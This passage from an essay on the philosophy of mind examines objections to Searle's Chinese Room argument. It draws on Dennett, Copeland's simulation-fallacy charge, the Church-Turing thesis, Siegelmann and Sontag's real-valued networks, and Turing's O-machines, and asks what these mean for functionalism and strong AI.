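In their framework, biology could matter in a second way. Even if consciousness depends on computation or causal structure, only certain materials might be able to have the right kind. Dennett held a similar view in 1987. He thought programming could be exactly what gives a thing a mind, but found it "empirically unlikely" that the right programs could run on anything except human brains. He could therefore agree with Searle that no desktop computer will ever understand Chinese, but reject Searle's reason.

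The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a different problem for Searle, about evolution. He allows that a system could behave just as intelligently as a person without understanding anything. But natural selection works on behaviour, so it couldn't favour an animal that understands over one that merely acts as if it does, and understanding would seem to have no advantage. This problem isn't very serious, because even if selection can't favour either of two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, animals still have to use one of them. The one that evolved may involve understanding.

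### Searle's own simulation fallacy

Copeland accuses Searle of a version of the mistake Searle warns against. Searle is right that a simulation need not have every property of the thing it simulates. But it is just as wrong to infer that if the simulation lacks a property, the thing it simulates lacks it too. A flight simulator never leaves the ground, but it doesn't follow that aeroplanes never do. According to Copeland, Searle reasons this way about networks of neurons when he argues that because the operator can simulate a network by hand without understanding Chinese, the network doesn't understand Chinese either.

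Searle's 1999 review in The New York Review of Books contains a case where simulating a capacity amounts to having it. Kurzweil had pointed out that some machines imitate the brain with networks of parallel processors instead of manipulating symbols. Searle answered that this was no help, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural net can.

This is a fair answer to the view that a network understands because of which computation it carries out, since the operator can carry out the same one. But it doesn't address the view that understanding depends on how the network's parts act on one another, because the operator only calculates what those parts would do, just as the man with the water pipes only imagined the water flowing. So Copeland's charge is correct for any theory on which the physical network matters, and not just the function it computes.

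### Brains that no program could simulate

To support his claim about neural nets, Searle cited the Church-Turing thesis and called it a mathematical result. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a routine method with pencil and paper. This doesn't imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. Copeland argues that a brain might have basic operations that no one could carry out by hand.

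The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests genuine randomness as an example, because computers normally generate "random" numbers by a fixed rule. This seems a minor obstacle, since the operator could toss a coin. Copeland has a more interesting example from Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed in 1994 that a universal Turing machine can't simulate certain networks whose connection strengths are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule, and these networks use them. A brain probably couldn't do this, because the noise in its signals would presumably drown out all but the first few digits.

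Turing described "O-machines", which can do things that no ordinary program can, in his 1938 thesis. An O-machine might be able to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Sprevak argued in 2007 that if the brain is an O-machine, Searle can't use the Chinese Room against a functionalist who says it is. Of the four steps, hand execution fails, because a person following a rulebook couldn't do what the machine does.

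That would protect functionalism, but not strong AI, from Searle's argument. Strong AI is about ordinary programs, and if the brain is an O-machine, no ordinary program could have the brain's full organisation. A program might still be enough for pain without copying the brain, just as a digital watch can keep time without copying clockwork. But defenders of strong AI could no longer argue that a program must feel pain because it does everything the brain does.
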